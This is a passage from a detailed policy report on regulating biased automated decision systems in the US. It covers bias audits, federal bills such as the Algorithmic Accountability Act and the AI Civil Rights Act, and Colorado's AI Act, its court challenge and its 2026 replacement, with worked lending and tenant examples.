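An employer that never tests its tool for bias can still lose a disparate-impact claim, so avoiding tests protects it less than it may think. For lenders outside the mortgage market, the new Regulation B strengthens the incentive not to test. Legislators could weaken that incentive by extending the self-test privilege to statistical studies, on condition that the company fixes the problems it finds. Plaintiffs would lose access to some evidence, but companies would never have produced much of it without the privilege.

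### Who audits the auditors

A bias audit's reliability depends on the auditor's competence. New York City checks neither auditors' qualifications nor their methods, and the 17 potential violations the Comptroller found included problems with auditors' independence. Employers and vendors also choose and pay their own auditors, so a firm that reports unfavorable results may lose clients to one that divides the data in a way that makes the results look better.

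In 2026 California passed a law to register AI auditors. Employers and regulators can at least use a public register to see who is in the business. Whether it improves audits will depend on what the state requires of auditors and whether it can penalise or remove those who do poor work. A registered auditor could still calculate an impact ratio at the wrong cut-off if the law requiring the audit sets no stricter standard.

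## Federal bills that would close the gaps

New York City's required audit covers little beyond selection ratios for race and sex. Since 2019, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in four successive Congresses to require a much fuller examination nationwide. The bill would require large companies to study their automated decision systems before and after using them, report the main findings to the FTC, and try to reduce any serious harm they found. Other legislators have proposed a ban on discriminatory algorithms, lighter reporting duties, and a study of gaps in financial regulation. None of these bills has become law.

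### Which companies the Algorithmic Accountability Act would cover

Wyden and seven other Democrats introduced the latest version, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, on 25 June 2025. One of them, Martin Heinrich, helped write the Senate roadmap. The bill defines an automated decision system as any software or process that uses computation to produce a basis for a decision. This definition is broad enough to include the spreadsheet in Judge Lin's Workday example.

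The bill defines the decisions it covers more narrowly. A "critical decision" has a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to certain services or opportunities, or on the cost or terms of those services or opportunities. The areas covered are education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing and legal services. The FTC could add others by rule.

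Size matters too. A company that uses a system for critical decisions would be subject to the bill if it meets any of these tests:

1. It averages more than $50 million a year in receipts over three years.
2. Its equity is worth more than $250 million.
3. It uses identifying information about more than a million consumers, households or devices to develop or run such systems.

The threshold is much lower for vendors that expect a company of the larger size to use their product for critical decisions, at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity. Workday would therefore have its own duties, whether or not a court found it to be an employer's agent.

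The bill also leaves a large gap because it covers only companies already subject to Section 5. That excludes banks and many of the universities and hospitals that make the decisions on the list. A vendor that sells a scoring model to a large bank would probably still have to assess it, because the bill seems to require only that the customer meet the size tests.

### What an impact assessment must contain

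The bill lists twelve tasks for an assessment and lets the FTC add more. A company replacing an older process must first describe that process and its known failures, so that it compares the new system with the old one. It must document where its data came from, why it used them and how well they represent the people the system will evaluate. It must also test the system's performance before launch and in real use, and explain any test it skipped.

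The company must also check whether the system performs differently by race, colour, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status or veteran status, and for combinations of these. This would cover differences by age and disability, which New York's audit does not. The company has to check only the traits it has information on. Unlike in New York, it may use proxies such as ZIP codes, as long as it documents the method.

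When the company finds a likely "material negative impact" on consumers, it must try to eliminate or reduce it in a timely manner. If it leaves the harm in place, it must record why, including the "non-discriminatory, compelling interest" that justifies it and why nothing else would serve that interest. "Compelling" is a stricter standard than courts apply in disparate-impact cases, but here it applies only to the company's written record, and the bill does not make an unjustified disparity illegal.

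The phrase "to the extent possible" qualifies the whole list. A company may report that it could not complete a task because a vendor withheld information, demographic data were too sensitive to collect, or the technology did not exist.

### One lender's duties

Suppose the online lender that refused Dana has $80 million a year in receipts and buys its scoring model from a vendor whose receipts are $8 million. The bill would cover both. The lender would have to disclose its status as a covered company to the vendor, and each would have to carry out its own assessment.

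Before switching to the new model, the lender describes its old scorecard and tests the model on past applications. It consults its own staff and, as far as possible, outsiders such as consumer advocates, and records which of their recommendations it rejected and why. It has no data on applicants' race, so it has to estimate it. If it finds the gap in approvals from the earlier example, it must try to narrow it. In that example, adding verified rent payments narrowed the gap without raising defaults, so the lender would find it hard to justify leaving the model unchanged. It would have to do this work even though the new Regulation B no longer treats such a gap as a violation.

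The lender then sends the FTC a summary report before launch and every year after that. The summary includes the test results, the differences between groups, the harms the lender found and what it did about them. The lender keeps the full assessment and its supporting records until three years after it retires the model. The lender doesn't have to submit the full assessment, though the FTC could demand it in an investigation.

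Dana would gain much less. The lender must assess whether applicants get notice that it uses a model, can opt out or appeal, and can learn which factors would have changed the decision if different. In Dana's case, improving any two of her three weak factors would have brought her to the pass mark of 620. Knowing that would be more useful to her than the reasons Regulation B entitles her to. But the bill only makes the lender examine whether it offers such an explanation, and the lender could record that it offers none.

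A loan applicant could look up the lender in a public repository, which the FTC would update every quarter. Among other things, an entry would name the company, the decision its system makes, its data sources and the type of measure it uses to judge performance, and would link to any appeal page. The bill does not require the entry to include the results of those measurements, so researchers could learn that a lender measures default rates without learning whether it refuses Black applicants more often. The FTC's annual report would contain only trends and anonymised lessons.

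If the lender ignored its duties, the FTC could treat this as a breach of an FTC rule. It could then seek civil penalties for a first violation, and it would have an easier route to refunds than under Section 5 alone. State attorneys general and other authorised state officials could also sue, but Dana could not.

The FTC would have to appoint at least 50 people to a new Bureau of Technology within two years, and could add 25 to its enforcement division. The agency would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years later. If Congress had passed the bill the day Wyden introduced it, companies would not have had to comply until June 2029.

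### How the bill changed

Wyden and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the first version in the Senate in April 2019, and Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced it in the House. Wyden called it "a critical first step" against biased algorithmic decisions, according to the Congressional Record (2019). The bill would have covered "high-risk" automated decision systems and required separate assessments of data protection. Companies could have chosen whether to publish the results.

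The 2022 version was almost a new bill. The sponsors replaced "high-risk" with the list of critical decisions, set the lower threshold for vendors, and added the reports to the FTC, the public repository and the extra staff. A law-journal article, *The Algorithmic Accountability Act and the Future of Algorithmic Regulation*, quotes a description of the rewrite as putting "consumer impacts at the forefront". The changes addressed the first version's most obvious weakness, that neither regulators nor the public would have learned what companies found.

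The bill has changed little since then. The 2025 version has the same thresholds, decisions and staffing figures as the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*. The number of Senate sponsors fell from twelve in 2023 to eight in 2025, and no Republican senator has sponsored any version.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, first introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024, and he and Clarke reintroduced it on 2 December 2025. It comes closer to what civil-rights groups had wanted from the roadmap. The House text of the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* would ban selling or using an algorithm that causes an unjustified disparate impact in an important decision or otherwise discriminates.

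The test for disparate impact follows HUD's 2013 rule, with a change that helps plaintiffs. A court would presume that an algorithm is a single practice unless the company proved that its parts can be separated, so someone in Mary Louis's position would not need to guess which part of a secret score caused the disparity. Because the protected traits include source of income, a score that penalised housing vouchers could be unlawful without any evidence about race.

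The bill also has a wider reach. It covers credit, work, housing and insurance, as well as elections, policing, government benefits and any business open to the public, which would include a pharmacy that uses facial recognition on its shoppers. It also covers software that affects who sees information about such opportunities, as Facebook's software did with housing advertisements. It has no size threshold, and the FTC could enforce it against banks, airlines and non-profits.

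Developers and deployers would have to evaluate an algorithm before using or selling it. A company that decided harm was plausible would have to hire an independent auditor, while one that decided it was not could file that finding with the FTC and skip the audit. Companies would still classify themselves, as they do in New York, but the FTC would know which ones had claimed that harm was not plausible. Deployers would have to repeat the evaluation every year. Companies would send full audits to the FTC within 30 days, and the FTC would publish them with trade secrets and personal data removed. Companies would still choose and pay their auditors.

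Other duties would require a company to make sure that its algorithm performs reasonably well and as advertised, and would bar it from knowingly using the algorithm for a purpose that nobody had evaluated. An employer that scored video interviews with a useless tool would break the law even if the tool worked equally badly for all applicants.

People affected by these decisions would get a short notice and, once the FTC had written the rules, a way to appeal to a human. In some cases they could ask for a human to decide from the start. They would not get a right to an explanation, but the FTC would have 18 months to study whether one is feasible.

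The largest difference is that individuals could sue. A court could award triple damages or $15,000 for each violation, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages and lawyers' fees. If each of the 15,000 people in the Workday collective proved one violation, the total could reach $225 million. Companies could not use arbitration clauses to block these suits. States could seek $15,000 for each violation or 4 percent of a company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater.

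### Tiers, privacy and a study of gaps

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, took a lighter approach in S. 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, which four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored. The bill sorted AI systems by use. As introduced, it defined a "high-impact" system as one built to make decisions that significantly affected access to housing, work, credit, education, health care or insurance, in a way that posed a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. A "critical-impact" system posed similar risks in areas such as criminal justice, critical infrastructure and the collection of biometric data without consent.

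As introduced, the bill would have required companies to file transparency reports with the Commerce Department on high-impact systems. For critical-impact systems, they would have had to assess risks and certify their own compliance with standards. A hiring tool would have been in the lighter, high-impact tier, with no outside audit and no right for applicants to sue. The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the whole text before reporting the bill in December 2024.

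The American Privacy Rights Act offered the best chance of a general civil-rights rule for data. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, both from Washington State, published a draft in April 2024. One section would have forbidden companies to use personal data in ways that discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or disability. The same section would have required impact assessments of risky algorithms, and another would have let people opt out of having an algorithm make important decisions about them. A House committee had approved similar civil-rights language in 2022, as part of an earlier privacy bill, by 53 votes to 2.

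In June 2024, a month after the roadmap, House Republicans published a new draft without the civil-rights and algorithm provisions. Civil-rights groups turned against the bill, and House Republican leaders had their own objections. On 27 June, the committee cancelled its vote shortly before it was due to begin. The 2022 vote shows that such provisions once had wide bipartisan support, at least as part of a bargain that also offered businesses a single national privacy law.

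The roadmap's own proposal was the most modest. Section 3 of S. 3050, which the four senators had introduced in October 2023, would have required the federal financial regulators to report on how firms use AI, how the agencies supervise that use, and what further powers they might need. It would have put no duties on lenders. The report could have shown which regulators can inspect a vendor's model and which need new authority.

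### The bills against the four gaps

| Bill | Does it reach the responsible company? | What would regulators see? | Would the person learn the reason? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (2025) | Large users and their vendors, but not banks or most non-profits | A summary before launch and every year | No; the company only assesses what it tells people | FTC and state officials |
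| AI Civil Rights Act (2025) | Users and developers of any size, including banks | Full audits, where a company finds that harm is plausible | No; a notice, an appeal and a study of explanations | FTC, states and individuals |
| S. 3312, as introduced | Organisations that deploy high-impact or critical-impact systems | Transparency reports or risk assessments | No | Commerce Department, with the Justice Department |
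| American Privacy Rights Act, April 2024 draft | Most companies that handle personal data, with more duties for large ones | Impact assessments and evaluations of algorithm design | No; a notice and an opt-out | FTC, states and, for some duties, individuals |
| S. 3050, Section 3 | No companies | Regulators would report to Congress | No | Not applicable |

None of the bills would give job applicants or tenants the right to specific reasons for a denial, which borrowers have had since 1976. The bills go furthest on access to information, in line with the roadmap's request, but applicants would still struggle to learn why they were rejected.

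### Objections, and how the sponsors answer them

The earliest detailed criticism came from the Center for Data Innovation, an industry-friendly think tank. *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) argued that the bill defined high-risk systems too broadly and that Congress should study algorithmic accountability before regulating it. The 2022 bill's list of critical decisions met part of this objection, but the definition of an automated decision system is still very broad, and a large company might have to list hundreds of ordinary programs before deciding which ones matter.

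Cost is harder to judge because the Congressional Budget Office has to estimate a bill's costs only after a committee approves it, and no committee has approved the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The burden would be heaviest for a small vendor with $5 million in receipts, which might have to keep testing its product by race, age and disability. The sponsors tried to limit this by having the FTC consider administrative burden and give companies guidelines on which systems to assess first. The AI Civil Rights Act would cost small businesses more, since even a landlord with a few apartments would have to evaluate a screening tool before using it and again every year.

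Concessions on cost make the duties vaguer. A company that must "attempt" to mitigate a harm, "to the extent possible", can argue that almost any sincere effort complies. The FTC can seek penalties for breaking a rule only if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was prohibited, so violations of an unclear duty are hard to punish. The sponsors left the detail to FTC rules, but the current commissioners have promised to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims and would be unlikely to write demanding rules.

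Critics could fairly call the Algorithmic Accountability Act paperwork without a remedy. A lender could report a racial gap every year and keep its model, as long as it tried to narrow the gap and explained why it failed. The bill would still improve on New York's law, because companies would have to look for a fix and state attorneys general would not depend on complaints from people who don't know that software judged them. Reports could also give regulators a reason to open a case under another statute. Because of that risk, and because the bill gives companies no privilege for candid assessments, their lawyers would have a strong interest in cautious wording.

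The AI Civil Rights Act supplies the remedy, which also gives the strongest support to the complaint that disparate-impact law pushes companies to balance groups. In the lender's case, for every 1,000 applicants from each group, 180 fewer Black applicants than white applicants get loans. If a court counted each lost loan as a violation, damages could reach $2.7 million. The model trained with a heavy penalty for disparity would cost the lender about $30,000 in extra defaults for every 1,000 loans. Many lenders would choose that model even if they could have defended the original in court.

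The AI Civil Rights Act partly addresses this objection. A disparity is unlawful only if it is unjustified, and a company may test its algorithm for bias without the test itself counting as a violation. Existing civil-rights duties also stay in force, so an employer still could not adjust test scores by race. The Algorithmic Accountability Act is more direct, accepting that a company may leave a harm in place when the fix "would violate civil rights or other laws". Adding a similar clause to the AI Civil Rights Act, and lowering minimum damages for companies that had completed an honest audit, would weaken the objection while keeping the ban.

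The sponsors defend the bill mainly by pointing to the harm. The Office of Rep. Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) describes it as a way to prevent companies from using biased algorithms in critical decisions and to ensure that companies test algorithms before and after use. According to Whitford's *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch* (2025), the sponsors also presented the bill as a minimum standard that states could build on, at a time when congressional Republicans reportedly wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

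### How far the bills got

| Bill | Introduced | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 | April 2019 | Committee; lapsed in January 2021 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 | February 2022 | Committee; lapsed in January 2023 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 | September 2023 | Committee; lapsed in January 2025 |
| S. 3050 | October 2023 | Committee; lapsed in January 2025 |
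| S. 3312 | November 2023 | Reported to the full Senate in December 2024; lapsed weeks later |
| American Privacy Rights Act | June 2024 | Committee vote cancelled; lapsed in January 2025 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025 | June 2025 | Senate and House committees |
| AI Civil Rights Act of 2025 | December 2025 | Senate and House committees |

Thune's bill was the only one of these that a committee sent to the full Senate. It had sponsors from both parties and did not include a ban, private lawsuits or independent audits. It had lapsed by the time Thune became majority leader in January 2025.

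As of early September 2026, LegiScan's bill-tracking page *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) showed no action on Wyden's bill after its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it. LegiScan listed 31 Democrats and no Republicans behind Clarke's House bill of the same name, which had been in the Energy and Commerce Committee since September 2025. The Senate version of the AI Civil Rights Act was also still in committee, according to LegiScan.

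Sponsors sometimes attach a stalled bill to a defence or spending package in December, so anyone following these proposals should check Congress's website for late amendments. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Wyden, Markey and Clarke would then have to reintroduce their bills, under new numbers, in the next Congress.

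## Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

While Congress left Wyden's bill in committee, Colorado passed a law with many of the same duties. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, on 17 May 2024. It would have required companies to look for discrimination in AI systems used in important decisions and take reasonable care to prevent it. The law never took effect in practice. Legislators postponed it, a federal court barred the state from enforcing it, and in May 2026 Polis signed a narrower replacement, Senate Bill 26-189.

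### The 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. The covered decisions concerned education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. For example, a tenant-screening score that a landlord consulted would have qualified.

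The law's central term was "algorithmic discrimination", defined as any unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected trait. The traits included some that few federal statutes mention, such as limited proficiency in English and reproductive health. Because the definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, and the law set no new test for when a disparity is illegal, a company with a good defence under existing civil-rights law would not have been discriminating under this one either.

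The act also let a company test its own system for bias without the test counting as discrimination. A second exception let a company use AI for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". For example, an engineering firm could have used software to find more women to invite to apply. This exception did not cover choosing from the pool, and it did not excuse a breach of any other discrimination law.

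Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If the attorney general sued, a court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had met the law's more specific duties. Under those duties, developers mostly had to disclose information. They had to tell deployers what kind of data they had trained the system on, what its limits were and how they had tested it for discrimination. If a developer learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

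A deployer had to:

1. run a risk-management programme, which had to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
2. complete an impact assessment for each system, then repeat it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification;
3. check every year that the system was not causing discrimination, and report any it found to the attorney general within 90 days;
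4. tell people about the system before it made or influenced a decision about them;
5. after an adverse decision, give the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

The impact assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any risk of discrimination and what the deployer had done about it. Deployers would have kept these documents themselves. The attorney general could demand them, but the public could not get them through an open-records request. Wyden's bill would have gone further by requiring companies to send the FTC a summary automatically, though unlike Colorado's act it had a $50 million threshold. In Colorado, deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions, but they still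 had to use reasonable care, give notices and offer appeals.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation through testing, user feedback or internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

### The cost argument and the delay

Governor Jared Polis told legislators in a letter that he was signing the law with reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (Forman, Glasser and Shah, 2024). Soon afterwards, Polis, the bill's Senate sponsor Robert Rodriguez, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce the law, signed a joint letter promising to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns (KUNC, *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over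 AI regulation ends with watered-down law*, 2026).

Companies objected mainly to the cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports widespread fear in the industry that technology firms would avoid doing business in the state. Polis made a similar argument about the burden on businesses and on state and local government, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Negotiations between businesses and consumer advocates failed in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that August. Legislators agreed only to delay the act's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

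Supporters of the law could reasonably answer objections about cost, since one assessment could cover a group of comparable systems, an assessment done for another law could count, and small deployers could usually skip the assessment. Objections about legal uncertainty were harder to answer. A company that found a gap between groups had to work out whether the gap was unlawful, whether it had been foreseeable and whether the company had done enough about it, without any court decisions under the new law to guide it. The presumption of reasonable care helped only with the last question.

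Polis then formed a working group of people from technology, business, labour and the law. Its framework became SB 26-189, which legislators introduced on 1 May 2026 and passed in under two weeks, with few changes and little resistance, KUNC reports. By then the state was also defending the old law in court.

### X.AI v. Weiser

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver on 9 April 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) summarises the suit's four constitutional claims.

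The first concerns free speech. xAI says that the law compels speech, discriminates by content and viewpoint, and burdens the rights of xAI's users. Baker Botts notes that the company relies on 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. NetChoice, a technology trade group, similarly argues that every stage of AI development involves editorial judgement, and that Colorado was imposing its own view of fairness. This argument is serious when applied to a chatbot's answers to political questions, but much weaker for a score that leads a landlord to refuse a tenant, because the state has long regulated such refusals and the duty of care applied only to systems that played a substantial part in such decisions.

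The second claim rests on the Commerce Clause, which limits how far a state can regulate business elsewhere. xAI is a Nevada company based in Palo Alto, with no Colorado office. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports xAI's objection that the law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), when it upheld a California law that in practice regulated pig farms in other states. The Colorado law also covered only developers that did business in the state.

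Third, xAI argues that the law is too vague to satisfy due process. According to Baker Botts, xAI alleges in its complaint that legislators left "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" undefined. The statute defines the first two at length but does not define "historical discrimination", which appears only in the diversity exception.

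In its fourth claim, under the Equal Protection Clause, xAI challenges the same exception. It argues that Colorado enforced a double standard based on race by permitting AI that increases diversity while restricting AI that disfavours a group.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April, and the court agreed. Barnes & Thornburg (2026) describe the move as part of the administration's campaign against state AI laws, which began with an executive order in December 2025. The department made only an equal-protection claim, but a broader one than xAI's. According to Proskauer, it argued that a duty to prevent the "risk" of unequal outcomes forces companies to discriminate by race, sex and religion. When the department announced the intervention, it accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

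This argument applies the administration's general case against disparate-impact law to a state. It has the same weakness, because a duty to take reasonable care against unlawful disparities does not require equal results. The attack on the diversity exception is stronger. Since the 2023 Harvard ruling, courts have left governments little room to favour racial groups as a remedy for discrimination by society at large. Colorado could have replied that the exception did not permit discrimination, since an employer that preferred applicants by race would still have violated Title VII. A judge who rejected that reply might have struck down only the exception.

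On 27 April a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026). Because the order granted a joint motion, it was not a ruling on the merits, HR Dive reports. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Weiser also confirmed he would not enforce the old law over the summer.

The starting date of 30 June therefore passed without consequences. The repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so the old duties may formally have applied for six months, though nobody could enforce them. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* nevertheless says the state scrapped the law before it could take effect, as do most lawyers.

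### What the new law covers

Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It replaces "high-risk" AI with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). ADMT is technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. It need not involve machine learning. The definition excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets that a human has to analyse, and tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review.

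Duties arise only when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. That phrase has two parts, and both must be true:

1. The output is more than a trivial factor in the decision.
2. The output affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending people, or by narrowing the options.

This test is much wider than the one in New York City's audit law. New York's law doesn't cover a recruiter who gives equal weight to a software score and an applicant's experience, but Colorado's probably does. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that no exemption applies merely because a human reviews each output.

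The replacement covers slightly fewer kinds of decisions than the original act. It drops legal services and expressly excludes advertising, marketing, search and fraud prevention. Facebook's delivery of housing advertisements, the subject of the Justice Department's case against Meta, would be outside the law. So would chatbots, as long as nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. The law still lists "essential government services and public benefits", but the state's Department of Law has said that it does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). In that category, the law would therefore cover mainly private contractors, although an agency's decision about a person's benefits can matter more to that person than anything a company decides.

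Several industries get special treatment (Holland & Knight, 2026). Insurers count as compliant if a separate Colorado statute governs their algorithms. Most health-care providers are exempt from nearly all the duties, except in employment. A lender can use its federal adverse action notice if that notice also contains what Colorado requires. The new law has no exemption for small deployers, so a landlord with five employees owes the same notices as one with 5,000.

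### Notices, correction and human review

A developer must give deployers a general statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also tell them about material updates. These duties apply only when the developer marketed, configured or licensed the system for consequential decisions. The developer no longer has to test for discrimination or describe how it tested.

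The deployer must give clear notice before it uses the system. A prominent link or posting near where people apply is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it, with instructions for finding out more. On request, the person can learn the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

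The 2024 law would have required companies to give the "principal reason or reasons" for refusing someone, but the new law doesn't. A landlord could comply by writing that a screening score contributed heavily to the refusal, without mentioning what lowered the score. The new law lets the attorney general write rules on how companies describe the technology's role, and those rules can narrow this gap. But borrowers still have a clearer right to reasons under federal credit law than Colorado's tenants and job applicants have under the new law.

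After an adverse outcome, a person can also correct factual errors in the data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. This resembles the right to dispute a credit report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and training in how to review it, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The old law did not specify what human review involved, so a company could have complied by having a clerk glance at the score and confirm it. The new standard is better, but a company can more easily avoid it by citing expense.

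### Who pays for discrimination

SB 26-189 removes the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with the requirements for a risk programme and an annual assessment. A company could comply fully with the new law even if its software refused Black applicants twice as often as white ones. It would still be subject to existing discrimination law, and the statute provides that complying with the new duties is no defence.

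The statute is more useful on vendor liability. It provides that both developers and deployers may be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws for a decision that covered technology materially influenced, and it requires courts to divide fault between them. In the federal cases against SafeRent and Workday, the parties spent years arguing about whether a vendor could be sued at all. A vendor in Colorado may still argue that the provision only divides liability that existing law already imposes, since the statute creates no new right to sue. The wording favors the plaintiff on this question, but no court has considered it.

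A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a landlord buys a model designed for credit-card marketing and uses it to screen tenants, the landlord bears the liability. The statute also voids contract clauses that require one party to indemnify the other for the other's own discrimination. Vendors often write such clauses into their standard terms, and Holland & Knight advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

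As before, only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. ArentFox Schiff put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires at the start of 2030. For the first fiscal year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 and assumed the work would take 0.4 of one full-time employee. With so few staff, the department will probably depend on complaints, as New York City did.

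| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | ADMT that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None beyond existing law |
| Risk programme and impact assessment | Yes, with an exemption for many small deployers | No |
| What the developer tells the deployer | Uses, data, limits, and how it tested for discrimination | Uses, data, limits and instructions |
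| What the attorney general can see | Assessments on demand; reports of discrimination within 90 days | Compliance records, kept for three years |
| Notice before the decision | Direct to the person where possible | A prominent link or posting is enough |
| After a refusal | Principal reasons, the system's role, types and sources of data | The system's role within 30 days; data details on request |
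| Human review | If technically feasible; no standard for the reviewer | If commercially reasonable; detailed standard for the reviewer |
| Vendor's liability for discrimination | Attorney general could sue over lack of reasonable care | Court divides fault in suits under state discrimination law |
| Private suits under the law itself | No | No |
| Start | Postponed to 30 June 2026; never enforced | 1 January 2027 |

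### One rejected tenant

Suppose Rosa applies for an apartment in Denver. The landlord, a company with 80 employees, uses a vendor's software that scores applicants out of 100 and recommends refusing anyone below 60. Rosa scores 52. She lost five points for the eviction of another woman with the same name, and more for a short credit history. The score does not take into account that she has paid her rent on time for nine years.

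Under the 2024 law, the landlord would have told Rosa about the software before deciding. After refusing her, it would have given the eviction and her credit history as the principal reasons and told her where the data came from. She would have spotted the error at once, gotten it corrected and appealed. The landlord would also have had to check every year whether the software unlawfully disadvantaged groups such as Hispanic applicants. If it found that the credit factor did, it would have had to tell the attorney general, who could then have asked what the landlord had done about it, though Rosa might never have heard of this.

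Under the 2026 law, she sees a link on the application page. Within 30 days of the refusal, she gets a letter saying that a screening score contributed to it. The letter does not have to mention an eviction. To find the mistake, she has to ask for the types and sources of data, learn that they include court records, and then request those records. If the vendor's report is a consumer report, federal law gives her a second way to get it.

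Correcting the eviction would raise her score to 57, still below 60. She cannot demand that the landlord correct the score itself, because the right of correction does not cover scores. The human review therefore matters most to her. A reviewer who followed the statute would look at nine years of rent receipts and could overrule the software. By then the landlord may have let the flat to someone else, since neither law would have required it to hold the flat while she appealed.

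If Rosa believes the software discriminates, she can sue the landlord and the vendor under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. If she wins $50,000 and the court assigns 70 percent of the fault to the vendor, the vendor owes $35,000 and the landlord $15,000, whatever their contract says about indemnity. If the vendor goes bankrupt, she may collect only the landlord's share, because the statute does not make each defendant liable for the full amount. She would also start with less evidence, because the landlord never had to assess the software for discrimination.

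### The attorney general's rules

Weiser's department published proposed rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October. At a hearing on 26 October, witnesses disagreed about when software "materially influences" a decision, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). The draft presumed that certain kinds of output influence a decision. Some witnesses wanted the test to depend on how much the decision-maker had relied on the software, so that the law would not cover a company if a human had independently reached the same result. The US Chamber of Commerce also wanted a narrower presumption, closer to the statute's wording, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

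The department had the stronger argument. The statute expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions on this question. It is also very hard to know what a manager would have decided if they had not seen the score of 52, and only the company has records that might show it.

The Chamber had a stronger case on timing. Companies would get the final rules only weeks before they had to comply, and the department had published no estimate of what compliance would cost. The Chamber asked for twelve months, or at least staged deadlines. In a cover letter, the department had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw replied that the promise does not bind future enforcement, which matters because Weiser's term ends in January 2027.

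Banks and other lenders complained about overlap with federal credit notices, and financial firms wanted an exemption for consumer reports. This exemption could remove many tenant-screening reports from the law, which would leave Rosa with little more than her federal rights. Consumer advocates warned against weakening people's rights in this way. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay filed joint comments asking for stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing.

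The department adopted the rules on 19 November. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), they treat an output as potentially influencing a decision if the person responsible reviews it, if someone uses it to filter or narrow the information considered, or if no human is meaningfully involved. The firm gives the example of a manager who receives several hundred applications ranked by AI and mostly interviews those at the top. The law may apply even though the manager makes every hiring decision. Workday's main argument in Mobley, that its customers' recruiters decide whom to reject, would not take those customers outside Colorado's law.

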